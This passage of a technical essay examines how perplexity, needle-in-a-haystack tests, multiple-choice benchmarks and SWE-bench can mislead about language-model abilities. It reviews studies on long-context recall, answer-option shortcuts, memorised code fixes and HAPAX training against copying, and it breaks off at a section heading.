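Average loss is also the training objective, so training does little to improve a skill that hardly affects it. Linear attention has poor recall even though its fixed-size memory has capacity to spare. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single DeltaNet layer, with the same memory as one layer of their language models, purely to recall arbitrary pairs. It retrieved 3,442 of the 4,096 pairs in a 16,000-token text.

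A complete DeltaNet language model used its memory much less well. After reading a passage of 2,048 tokens, it correctly predicted 56 percent of the tokens in a second copy, against 95.4 percent for softmax attention. With a passage of 4,096 tokens, reading the first copy hardly improved its predictions. Further training on copying alone raised its accuracy at that length to 99.8 percent, but its accuracy on text without an earlier copy fell from 49.4 to 22.4 percent.

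Lindqvist and Orvieto then tried two milder changes during the last fifth of training:

1. They copied short stretches of text, 64 tokens long on average, to later places in the same document. With copies making up about a tenth of the text, the share of AR hits rose from 1.7 to 2.86 percent.
2. They gave up to five times the usual weight to tokens that the model predicted much better with the full text than with a window of at most 512 tokens. The gain had to exceed 1 nat.

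With both changes, KDA's accuracy rose from 21.0 to 39.1 percent at extracting facts from documents and from 30.2 to 35.1 percent on questions with a supporting document. But its loss on ordinary held-out text got worse by 0.054 nats. When KDA was trained this way from the start, its extraction accuracy reached 48.9 percent, close to the 52.1 percent that softmax attention reached with standard training.

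A developer who chose the version with the lower average loss would have discarded the one that extracts almost twice as many facts. With the new training, KDA improved by 0.48 nats on distant AR hits and overtook the softmax model with standard training. But these tokens are so rare that the improvement lowers the average loss by only 0.0014 nats, far too little to offset the higher loss on other tokens. Softmax attention also improved with the new training and stayed 0.22 nats ahead of KDA on distant AR hits, so the difference between the designs remained. The models are small and each setting had only one training run, so small differences are unreliable, but a near doubling of extraction accuracy is unlikely to be noise.

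One of their comparisons also shows the limits of the AR-hit slice. Giving AR hits five times the usual weight greatly reduced the loss on those tokens but raised extraction only to 23.6 percent. Selecting tokens by how much they gained from long context, without adding any copied text, raised it to 29.5 percent. A repeated rare pair is a convenient sign that recall could help, but a model can complete many such pairs from nearby text. Many facts worth retrieving also never occur in a repeated pair.

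### Averaging only the tokens that need distant text

Fang and colleagues also built a score by comparing long and short context. They began with the LongEval test, in which a model has to find a given line in a long list and report the number on it. Most of the expected reply is a stock phrase that repeats the question, and only the number requires the list. As the list grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, the accuracy of the model CLEX-7B fell from 82 to 24 percent. Its perplexity on the number rose from 1.31 to 2.59, while its perplexity on the rest of the reply barely changed, from 2.22 to 2.24. Averaging over the whole reply would have diluted the rise that accompanied the loss of accuracy, because most of the tokens belong to the stock phrase.

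Ordinary documents have no labels to show which tokens matter. To find them, Fang and colleagues use a separate, capable model as an evaluator and compute two quantities for each token x:

LSD(x) = ln P(x | long context) − ln P(x | short context)

LCL(x) = ln P(x | long context)

The long-short difference, LSD, measures how much the distant text helps. The long-context likelihood, LCL, shows whether the evaluator can predict the token reasonably well at all. A token counts as a key token if LSD is above 2 and LCL is above −2. In other words, the distant text must multiply its probability by more than 7.4, and the resulting probability must exceed about 13.5 percent. The second condition removes tokens that go from nearly impossible to merely very unlikely. The score, LongPPL, is then the perplexity of the model under test on the key tokens alone:

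LongPPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln P(xᵢ | long context) )

where the sum runs over the n key tokens.

Fang and colleagues computed LongPPL for nine models on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens, using the last 4,096 tokens as the short context. LongPPL had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks such as question answering and summarising. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower perplexity always goes with a proportionally higher score. For ordinary perplexity, the correlation was −0.11. On two other benchmarks, LongPPL's correlations were −0.86 and −0.84, while those for ordinary perplexity were weakly positive, meaning that models with higher perplexity tended to score slightly better.

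The correlation depends heavily on how the tokens are selected. Without the LCL condition, it almost disappeared. Using tokens in repeated phrases instead of key tokens gave only −0.41, in line with the modest benefit Lindqvist and Orvieto later got from weighting AR hits. The score also stopped working when each model selected its own key tokens. Eight of the nine models then scored between 1.64 and 1.75, presumably because a model that uses distant text poorly selects only the few tokens where it happens to use it well.

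Using an outside evaluator avoids that problem, but the choice of evaluator also affects the scores. With a large Qwen model as evaluator, Mistral-7B scored better than Qwen2-7B (2.68 against 2.99). With a large Mistral model as evaluator, Qwen2-7B scored better (2.73 against 3.49). Nine models are also a small sample for a correlation. LongPPL is clearly a better guide to long-document performance than ordinary perplexity in this comparison, but small differences between two models may reflect the evaluator as much as the models.

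### Confidence and correctness

Choosing better tokens does not cure every fault of perplexity. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, argue that the measure combines two things, how often a model is right and how confident it is. They consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions with the same confidence c every time and is right in a fraction a of cases. Its average loss is

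loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and always 99 percent confident. Its loss is 0.47. A second model is right 85 percent of the time and 85 percent confident, and its loss is 0.42. The less accurate model scores better because the first is penalized heavily for each confident mistake. That penalty is sensible if the user needs trustworthy probabilities, but misleading if the user wants to know which model is right more often. It applies to key tokens as much as to any others.

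Veličković and colleagues also proved that averaging can hide copying errors. If a model of a common type can copy some endless string of zeros and ones with complete confidence, however much of it the prompt contains, then there are other strings that it copies wrongly while its average loss on them approaches zero. For example, a model that has settled into copying zeros gets the last digit wrong when the string ends in a single 1, but the loss from that error almost vanishes when divided by the length of a long string. If the string has 1,000 digits and the model gives the final 1 a probability of 0.001, the error adds only 0.007 nats to the average. In their experiments, Google's Gemma 3 4B and a small model trained on copying both showed this pattern, though Gemma's results were noisier. They accept that LongPPL would probably suffer less from this problem because it averages over far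 fewer tokens, but their objection about confidence still applies.

Hu and colleagues found that as the context grew, their models put more probability on their top prediction whether or not it was correct. They suggest this growing confidence may help explain why perplexity keeps falling as context gets longer.

Ordinary perplexity can still be useful for predicting how well a model will learn from a set of texts. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained a model on 14 styles of answer to school mathematics problems, from bare answers to long worked solutions. Before training, they measured how predictable each style was to the model. Lower perplexity was associated with higher accuracy after training, with a rank correlation of 0.82. These texts are mostly short, and retrieving distant information matters little for this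 kind of prediction.

Even there, the average was misleading when Prasad and colleagues inserted irrelevant steps from other problems into short solutions. As the number of irrelevant steps rose from two to eight, perplexity improved from 3.43 to 2.86, but accuracy after training fell from 26.3 to 11.7 percent. The added steps probably lowered the average because they contained many easily predicted tokens, while making the solutions worse to learn from.

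### Needles with and without matching words

A needle-in-a-haystack test measures long-document recall more directly than prediction loss does. The evaluator hides a sentence in a long stretch of unrelated text and asks the model for the information in it. The usual version also allows an easy mechanism. Because the question repeats words from the hidden sentence, a model can find those words and copy what follows without understanding the question or the document.

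Lindqvist and Orvieto found that recall scores depend strongly on the wording of the prompt. They gave KDA texts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens with hidden numbers, identifiers or pairs of words. With the standard question, it produced 37.2 percent of the answers in full. Adding a colon to the end of the prompt raised that to 45.9 percent, and ending the prompt with the exact words that preceded the answer in the text raised it to 53.1 percent. After training for recall from the start, KDA scored 54.4 percent with the standard question and 83.8 percent with the exact words, so the gap between the two prompts grew from 15.9 to 29.4 percentage points.

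Scoring by token can hide failures here too. One task in the 2,000-token texts was to reproduce a long random identifier. KDA predicted 97 percent of the tokens correctly when it was given the correct preceding tokens at every step. When it had to generate the whole identifier from the same prompt, it got only 38 percent of identifiers entirely right. A gap this large is possible because small error rates add up over a long answer. If errors were independent, a model that gets 97 percent of tokens right would complete a 32-token answer without a mistake about 38 percent of the time.

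In early 2025, a benchmark called NoLiMa removed almost all the shared vocabulary between the question and the hidden sentence, so the model has to make the connection itself. For instance, the text might say that someone lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask who has been to Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the leading models at the time, scored 99.3 percent in short texts and 69.7 percent in texts of 32,000 tokens. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

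## How much of a benchmark score can shortcuts supply?

NoLiMa needed new questions to rule out word matching. On an existing benchmark, evaluators can run an easier check by hiding a part of each item that a model should need, such as the question itself, leaving only the answer options, or the passage or image that the question is about. The model's score on what remains is called the partial-input baseline. If it is well above chance, models can earn part of the benchmark score without the intended ability.

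*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports how models score on several current benchmarks when the material the questions ask about is removed. Models kept about two thirds of their accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions about pictures and diagrams, without the images, and about as much on Video-MME without the videos. On QuALITY, which asks about long articles, at least two of three models chose the right answer without the article for 50 percent of the questions, compared with 16 percent expected from guessing. Some of these answers may come from general knowledge and others from clues in the wording, and this test does not show which answers came from which.

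Partial-input baselines became well known around 2018 through research on textual inference, where a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Poliak et al. and Gururangan et al. hid the premise and found that a classifier could often still pick the right label. On one large dataset it was right about two thirds of the time, twice the rate of guessing, because the people who wrote the hypotheses had favoured certain words for each label. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published HANS, a test designed to defeat a related heuristic, assuming that a premise implies any hypothesis made of the same words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", but models that did well on the standard data mostly labelled such pairs as implications. Hiding the premise would not have exposed this heuristic, which needs both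 sentences, so a low partial-input baseline does not prove that a test is free of shortcuts.

### Answering from the options alone

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options without the question, then tested it on held-out items. The last column below corrects for guessing. If a model can identify the answer to a share s of the items and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is a = s + (1 − s)c, where c is the accuracy expected from chance, so s = (a − c) / (1 − c).

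| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Accuracy from options alone (%) | Share beyond guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |

HellaSwag items require choosing the most sensible continuation of a short description, and GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of those items. On MMMU-Pro, the classifier saw neither the question nor the image. Some clues to the correct answer are easy to spot. In one MMLU-Pro chemistry question, nine options are in joules per kelvin and the correct one is "0" with no unit. In a biology question, the correct option lists far more cell components than any other.

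A better classifier might extract more, but these figures show only how much the options could contribute to a score, not how much they contribute when a model also sees the question. The classifier was trained on each benchmark's options, and without that training Qwen3-4B scored only 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. On HellaSwag, though, clues in the options could account for all of a typical score. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) report in *BenchMarker*, a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, that ten language models averaged 78 percent on a sample of HellaSwag with the full items, less than the classifier scored without the descriptions.

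### How cleaning can make shortcuts worse

GoldenSwag should have had fewer shortcuts than HellaSwag. Chizhov and colleagues selected its items after finding that a prompted model could answer up to 70 percent of HellaSwag without the description. Without the description, prompted models did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier did better.

One likely reason is how HellaSwag was built. According to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), the original GPT model wrote the wrong endings, and a filter kept those that seemed plausible to a language model but nonsensical to people. *HellaSwag* (2019) describes the result as adversarial to every model its creators had access to. Such a filter removes only the clues that those models use. A later classifier can still learn other differences between the machine-written wrong endings and the right ones, which came from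 existing human text.

Cleaning can also raise the shortcut score by removing items on which the shortcut fails. In the *BenchMarker* audit, the share of items with several correct answers fell from 18 percent in HellaSwag to 4 percent in GoldenSwag. Suppose a classifier guesses on those items, getting 25 percent right, and identifies the human ending in 90 percent of the others. Its accuracy rises from 0.82 × 90 + 0.18 × 25, or about 78 percent, before the cleaning to 0.96 × 90 + 0.04 × 25, or about 87 percent, afterwards, even though no item has gained a new clue. Chandak and colleagues did not test how much either effect contributes.

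Adding answer options can also make shortcuts more effective. MMLU-Pro expands MMLU, a set of academic exam questions, from four options to ten, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the new ones. The expansion lowered the blind-guessing score from 25 to 10 percent, but the share of questions that the classifier could answer beyond guessing rose from 19 to 34 percent.

### Working out the missing question

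Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that a model shown only the answer options may succeed by inferring the question. One model, given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, reasoned that the question probably asked for a renewable resource and chose trees. This takes some knowledge of science, so a high score from the options alone does not prove that a benchmark is faulty.

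Researchers tested 12 models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from each of three benchmarks, showing them either the full question or only the answer options, with and without step-by-step reasoning. All 12 beat chance from the options alone, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent this way on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw the question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer barely helped it answer from the options alone.

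Researchers read 180 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers, to see how models succeeded. Half came from correct answers and half from wrong ones. In some traces, the model relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the question. On ARC, these guesses matched the real question 83 percent of the time when the model answered correctly and 9 percent when it answered wrongly.

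Traces can also show how to repair an item. One question asks which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Without seeing the question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer chose the correct answer.

A trace is only indirect evidence, because a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. The researchers ran several checks, such as planting duplicate options to see whether the traces mentioned them, and found no sign that the traces omitted such cues. Their objection is persuasive for ARC but much weaker for HellaSwag, where Chandak and colleagues got similar accuracy from DeBERTa, an older model with roughly 500 million parameters that writes no reasoning and is unlikely to reconstruct missing text.

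*BenchMarker* distinguishes shortcuts from correct answers reached by inferring the missing question. Three strong models try to answer each item from the options alone and then guess the question. The toolkit reports a shortcut if they choose the right answer but a language model judges that the guessed question differs in meaning from the real one. The best judge agreed with human labels on 82 percent of 271 test items. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, this rule reduced the apparent share of items with shortcuts from 83 to 6 percent. The share was still 31 percent on HellaSwag and 34 percent on GoldenSwag, a difference that could be sampling noise.

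With the full questions, ten models did no better overall on items with reported shortcuts than on the others, and removing those items did not change the models' ranking. Shortcuts of this kind therefore probably explain little of the difference between those models, though the affected items may also be harder in other ways. The toolkit's shortcut rule would treat recall as legitimate inference, because a model that remembers an item can "guess" its question perfectly. The toolkit looks for online copies separately, and Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues found 47 percent of TruthfulQA online.

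### Two repairs and their costs

Evaluators can remove the answer options. In answer matching, the model writes its own answer, and a second model checks it against a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested this on hard mathematics problems whose answers software can verify. They measured how well each grading method agreed with the verified results, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Answer matching reached 0.97 even with a checker of only 1.7 billion parameters. A far larger model that judged answers without a reference reached 0.72, and ordinary multiple choice reached 0.26, mostly because models got credit for problems they could not solve without the options.

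On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores fell by more than 20 percent across models, and the best models reached 60 percent. Only part of such a drop reflects clues in the options, because guessing also raises multiple-choice scores and recognising a correct answer is often easier than producing it. A model that knows 60 percent of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest would score 70 percent.

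Answer matching costs no more to run than multiple choice, because models write less when they aren't given options. The main drawback is that many questions have to be dropped because, without their options, they are too vague or have several correct answers. Human checkers accepted 126 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. For MMLU-Pro, an automatic filter kept 5,500 of 12,000 questions, and the checkers then accepted 493 of a sample of 800. Far fewer of the accepted questions concerned law, psychology or history, so the filtered test covers a different mix of subjects. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit by giving vague or multiple answers.

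Answer pooling keeps the options but makes it harder to succeed by eliminating them. Eltahir and colleagues take N questions about the same passage or topic, put all M of their options into one list, and ask the model to assign a different option to each question. The probability of getting the whole group right by guessing is

(M − N)! / M!

For five questions with four options each, the chance of guessing all five answers from the pooled options is about one in 1.9 million, compared with one in 1,024 when the questions are asked separately. Pooling doesn't require anyone to write new options or relabel answers. Eltahir and colleagues call the accuracy that a model loses under pooling its "elimination credit". The table gives four of their eleven results on QuALITY.

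| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Pooled (%) | Elimination credit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5 | 92.3 | 3.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6 | 56.2 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1 | 58.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 | 46.7 | 23.7 |

Multiple choice inflated the weaker models' scores and put gpt-oss-120b ahead of Gemma 3 12B. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models to 25.1 points. The best model led by 45.6 points in pooled accuracy, but the worst gained 20.5 points more from elimination credit.

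Long lists alone do not explain the losses. When Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options with answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well on QuALITY as under ordinary multiple choice. But calling the difference "elimination credit" overstates the role of elimination. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost accuracy mainly by choosing options that belonged to other questions, and a model with partial knowledge can choose these additional plausible answers even if it never relied on elimination.

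Pooling also requires questions that share a passage or topic, and it can make some questions ambiguous. An automatic check found that 7.5 percent of the QuALITY questions might have a second valid answer in the pool. All the models answered with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the credit may be smaller when they can reason at length.

### Leaked and remembered solutions in SWE-bench

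On a coding benchmark, a model may find the solution in the task description or remember it from training. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 solutions that a GPT-4-based agent had produced for the original SWE-bench and that had passed its tests. Since the benchmark has 2,294 tasks, these solutions amount to a score of 10.9 percent. Tasks whose description or comments contained the solution supplied 3.6 points of that score. Wrong, incomplete or misplaced changes that weak tests failed to catch supplied another 3.4 points, and sound solutions supplied only 4.0.

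Copying therefore accounted for at most a third of the score. Even that limit may be too high, because Aleithan and colleagues also counted solutions found in the comments, while according to OpenAI, the benchmark gives models only the original issue text and the code. Weak tests, a separate problem from copying and recall, also persisted. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that running all of the developers' tests lowered reported scores by 3.8 to 5.2 points.

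Comparisons with newer tasks suggest a larger effect but are harder to interpret. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports a best score of 19.25 percent on recent tasks, compared with 43.20 percent on SWE-bench Verified under the same settings. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so recall may not explain all of the 24-point gap. Among the recent tasks, the best system solved 22.96 percent of those from projects in the original SWE-bench and 18.89 percent of those from other projects, even though the other projects had less code. Familiarity is a more plausible explanation for this smaller, four-point gap.

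In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and published an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. A model that remembers the original fix can pass such a test when a competent programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to a parameter from a later release of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, though OpenAI did not show that they caused the rise. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs of recall and no model reproduced a complete fix.

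In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring how much of a score comes from recall. They first showed models each task description piece by piece, without giving them access to the code, and had experts check whether the models produced details they had not been given. Every model showed such knowledge on more than 65 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, for example by naming the files or functions involved. Every model also recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18 percent of tasks.

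Chen and colleagues then disguised the code without changing what it did. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote the code near the fault. "QuerySet", a familiar name in the web framework Django, might become "LedgerSuite". Three models lost between 6.0 and 11.2 points on the full benchmark, or 8 to 24 percent of their scores. A fourth, tested only on the 300 tasks with the clearest signs of recall, lost 14.4 points, or 25 percent of its score. Renaming lowered scores the most, while rewording the descriptions had little or no effect.

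Unfamiliar and less fitting names could also slow down a programmer who had never seen the project. To test for this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than the model, GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27 percent) with or without the disguise. A 24 percent loss, as on the older benchmark, would have been only four or five tasks, so this result alone is weak evidence. The number of actions the model took is more informative. The disguise increased it by 76 percent on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8 percent on the newer tasks, which suggests that much of the damage came from lost familiarity.

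Some of that familiarity is useful outside the test. A model that already knows Django's file layout helps programmers who work on Django, but that knowledge is no use on a company's private code.

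## Did a sudden rise in copying hide a gradual rise in other abilities?

Disguising familiar code removes an easy mechanism at test time, but Şahin and colleagues removed one during training by giving a model no credit for copying. They were testing the influential idea that language models develop in-context learning all at once, when induction heads form.

Olsson and colleagues found that over 75 percent of the final token-loss difference, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, appeared in the short window in which induction heads formed. A strong reading of this result is that models become able to use context suddenly and that other forms of in-context learning need induction heads to form first. Both claims could be false even though the jump is real. Copying could produce the jump while other abilities grew slowly and barely affected the score.

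### What ordinary training runs show

Yin and Steinhardt tracked attention heads across eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Function vector heads, which encode the task that the examples demonstrate, appeared around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while function vector scores rose slowly until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared and kept climbing gradually.

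Many of the heads that ended up as function vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction may help a head learn the more effective function vector mechanism, which then replaces it. Alternatively, function vector heads may combine induction with something else, so their induction scores fall as their attention is spread over more uses. The first explanation does not account for the function vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is hard to reconcile with the finding that removing such heads still hurts few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt proposed removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads would still develop.

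Copying itself may develop in more than one step. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, trained models with 162 million parameters and tested them on prompts made of 50 random sequences. Each prompt ended with the first 12 tokens of one sequence, and the model had to supply the remaining six. The token-loss difference had levelled off by about 1.85 billion training tokens, but accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at 15 billion.

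The strict test may explain part of the delay, because all six tokens must be right and small error rates per token add up. The timing of the surge also depended on the training settings. With three different batch sizes, copying developed after about 38,000 updates, regardless of how many tokens the model had seen. Randomly switching off a tenth of the attention connections during training made the surge come earlier, at 10 billion tokens instead of 15 billion. Two abilities that appear at the same time in one training run might therefore appear at different times in another.

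### Why a shared history does not settle the matter

An attention head may learn induction first because it is easy to learn and reduces the loss on many tokens, then change roles later. If it had not learned induction, it might have learned its later role directly, or another head might have filled that role. Olsson and colleagues also raised the possibility of a shared cause, in which models learn during the jump to combine the work of heads in different layers. Induction requires this, and other mechanisms may too.

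Ablating a finished model cannot show which of these possibilities is correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that ablations show only that the model needs a head at that checkpoint, not that the head's formation caused an ability to develop. Olsson and colleagues did intervene on formation by altering the architecture, but they measured the outcome with the token-loss difference, which copying alone can raise. Their experiment is therefore good evidence about copying but only weak evidence about other abilities.

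Removing induction heads during training was difficult. When Şahin and colleagues reset every head that began to act like an induction head, a model with 160 million parameters developed three times as many. When the researchers penalised the usual attention pattern instead, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. They concluded that they had to change what training rewarded.

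### Training without credit for copying

The resulting method is called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair of adjacent tokens already seen in the same context. If x₁, x₂, … are the tokens, the set of ignored, or masked, positions is

M = { j : (xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) for some i < j }

and the training loss is the average over the set U of all other positions:

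L = −(1/|U|) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t in U

Suppose each word is one token and the text reads "The red boat sank. One red boat floated." The second "boat" completes the repeated pair "red boat", so its loss does not count. The losses on the second "red" and on "floated" still count, because "One red" and "boat floated" are new pairs, even though an induction head would have predicted "sank" after the second "boat". The model can still read the masked tokens and use them to predict later ones.

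"Floated" shows that the HAPAX rule trains models against copying as well as removing the reward for it. The rule masks the loss on a token when repeating what followed the previous token earlier would correctly predict it. Wherever the loss still counts, that repetition would therefore give the wrong answer. The HAPAX model got worse at repeating natural text as training went on. Of the ten heads that attended most strongly to the token an induction head would copy, six made that token less likely, compared with two in an ordinary model.

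Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion parameters, on the same set of about 40 billion tokens. The rule masked 31.7 percent of them. To test copying, they gave the models 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and asked for the 25th. The HAPAX model's accuracy was 66 percent lower, in relative terms, than the ordinary model's. It also did worse on 23 of the 24 extractive tasks where the two models differed significantly. It picked the first of three listed words correctly 19.1 percent of the time, compared with 94.9 percent for the ordinary model.

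Any reduction in training signal might have had the same effect, so Şahin and colleagues trained a third model with the same number of masked positions, chosen at random. At step 5,000 it copied random sequences with 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with 13.3 percent for HAPAX. Its loss on held-out text was 2.70, close to the ordinary model's 2.67 and far below HAPAX's 3.76. So the choice of positions caused the loss of copying. The control run ended at that step, a quarter of the way through training, so we don't know how random masking would have affected other abilities by the end.

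In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80 percent, most of them suddenly. In the HAPAX model only one did, after a gradual rise over 1,800 steps. Function vector heads formed anyway, and removing them hurt abstractive tasks more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores did. This comes close to the experiment Yin and Steinhardt proposed, and it counts against the view that a wave of strong induction heads must come before function vector heads. A weaker version of that view remains possible, because some prefix matching survived. Part of it may come from the random weights at the start of training. When Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of an early layer from a partly trained model into an untrained one, the highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

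### Abstractive tasks and copied labels

The main comparison used 34 abstractive tasks with five examples in each prompt. The HAPAX model averaged 19.5 percent and the ordinary model 20.6 percent. If these tasks depended on verbatim copying, a model that had lost two thirds of its copying accuracy should have done much worse.

However, some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples by chance. In one task, the model must name the instrument a musician plays, and there are only four possible answers. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with examples that never contained the target answer. The HAPAX model's score rose to 22.1 percent, while the ordinary model's fell to 15.1 percent.

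| Task family (number of tasks) | Ordinary, usual examples (%) | HAPAX, usual examples (%) | Ordinary, answer kept out (%) | HAPAX, answer kept out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitals (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Questions and classification (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
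| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Ordinary few-shot accuracy, which was supposed to be a better measure than the token-loss difference, thus partly measured label copying. The ordinary model sorted news stories by topic with 32.7 percent accuracy under the usual prompts and 0.3 percent when the right label was missing from the examples. On the instrument task, its accuracy fell from 23.9 percent to zero. Averaged over all tasks, it lost 5.5 points, more than a quarter of its score. Copying may not account for the whole loss, because examples without the right label can also mislead a model that can do the task. If the examples show only the labels "Sports" and "Business", for instance, nothing in them indicates that "World" is allowed.

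Keeping the answer out of the examples also gives the HAPAX model an unfair advantage. The sentiment task has only two labels, positive and negative, so if the correct one is missing, all five examples carry the other. A model that avoids repeating labels will then be right without using the review's content, and HAPAX training encourages this avoidance. The HAPAX model's accuracy on sentiment rose from 17.4 to 36.8 percent when the correct label was missing, and in a larger version with 2.8 billion parameters it rose from 28.8 to 86.7 percent. Some of its lead under these prompts probably comes from avoiding repeated labels, which is a new easy mechanism.

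The usual prompts have the opposite bias, because a model scores lower on them if it avoids labels it has seen. The three question and classification tasks account for about 225 percent of the HAPAX model's overall deficit. Without them, it scores higher, at 20.4 percent to 18.8 percent.

Twelve tasks on word forms, meanings and translation avoid both problems, because their scores hardly change when the answer is kept out. On these tasks, the HAPAX model averaged 17.3 percent and the ordinary model 13.0 percent. The HAPAX model put 78.2 percent of verbs correctly into the past tense, compared with 55.3 percent for the ordinary model. Naming capitals is almost as clean a test, and under the usual prompts the HAPAX model scored 42.3 percent and the ordinary model 29.6 percent. The HAPAX model learned these skills with direct training on only about two thirds of the tokens.

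### The score with copying taken out

The token-loss difference gave very different results for the same kinds of model. Judged by this score alone, the HAPAX model had no in-context learning. In two additional pairs of runs, the ordinary model's score peaked at about 0.45 nats at step 1,600 and then settled at 0.42, while the HAPAX model's score stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative.

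Şahin and colleagues then computed the score only on texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token completed a repeated pair. The jump disappeared. The ordinary model's score rose gradually and did not differ significantly from the HAPAX model's.

An invented example shows how copying can produce such a jump without help from anything else. Suppose a model could copy the right answer for 10 percent of tokens at position 50 and 35 percent at position 500, since later positions have more earlier text to draw on. All other tokens have a loss of 4.0 nats throughout. When induction heads form, the loss on copyable tokens falls from 3.4 to 2.4 nats, equally at both positions. The token-loss difference is then

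before: (0.90 × 4.0 + 0.10 × 3.4) − (0.65 × 4.0 + 0.35 × 3.4) = 3.94 − 3.79 = 0.15

after: (0.90 × 4.0 + 0.10 × 2.4) − (0.65 × 4.0 + 0.35 × 2.4) = 3.84 − 3.44 = 0.40

This matches the size of the jump that Olsson and colleagues saw, even though predictions of the other tokens have not improved. If those predictions later improved by 0.05 nats only at position 500, the score would rise by just 0.03, which is easy to miss after a jump of 0.25.

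Anyone who used the token-loss difference to measure in-context learning in general would have made both of the errors described earlier. They would have seen false progress in the jump, which did not reflect improvement in uses of context other than copying. They would also have missed a change during the long plateau, when those other uses kept improving but the total stayed flat.

Few-shot results support the same order of events. In the additional runs, both models scored below 3 percent until step 3,000 on abstractive tasks with the answer kept out of the prompt, and then improved together. The ordinary model's token-loss difference had peaked 1,400 steps, or about 3 billion tokens, earlier. If abstractive learning had needed the jump in copying, the HAPAX model should have improved later or not at all. Yin and Steinhardt observed an earlier rise in few-shot accuracy, which may have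 come partly from label copying, but they had only eight checkpoints and could not date it precisely.

### How far the result reaches

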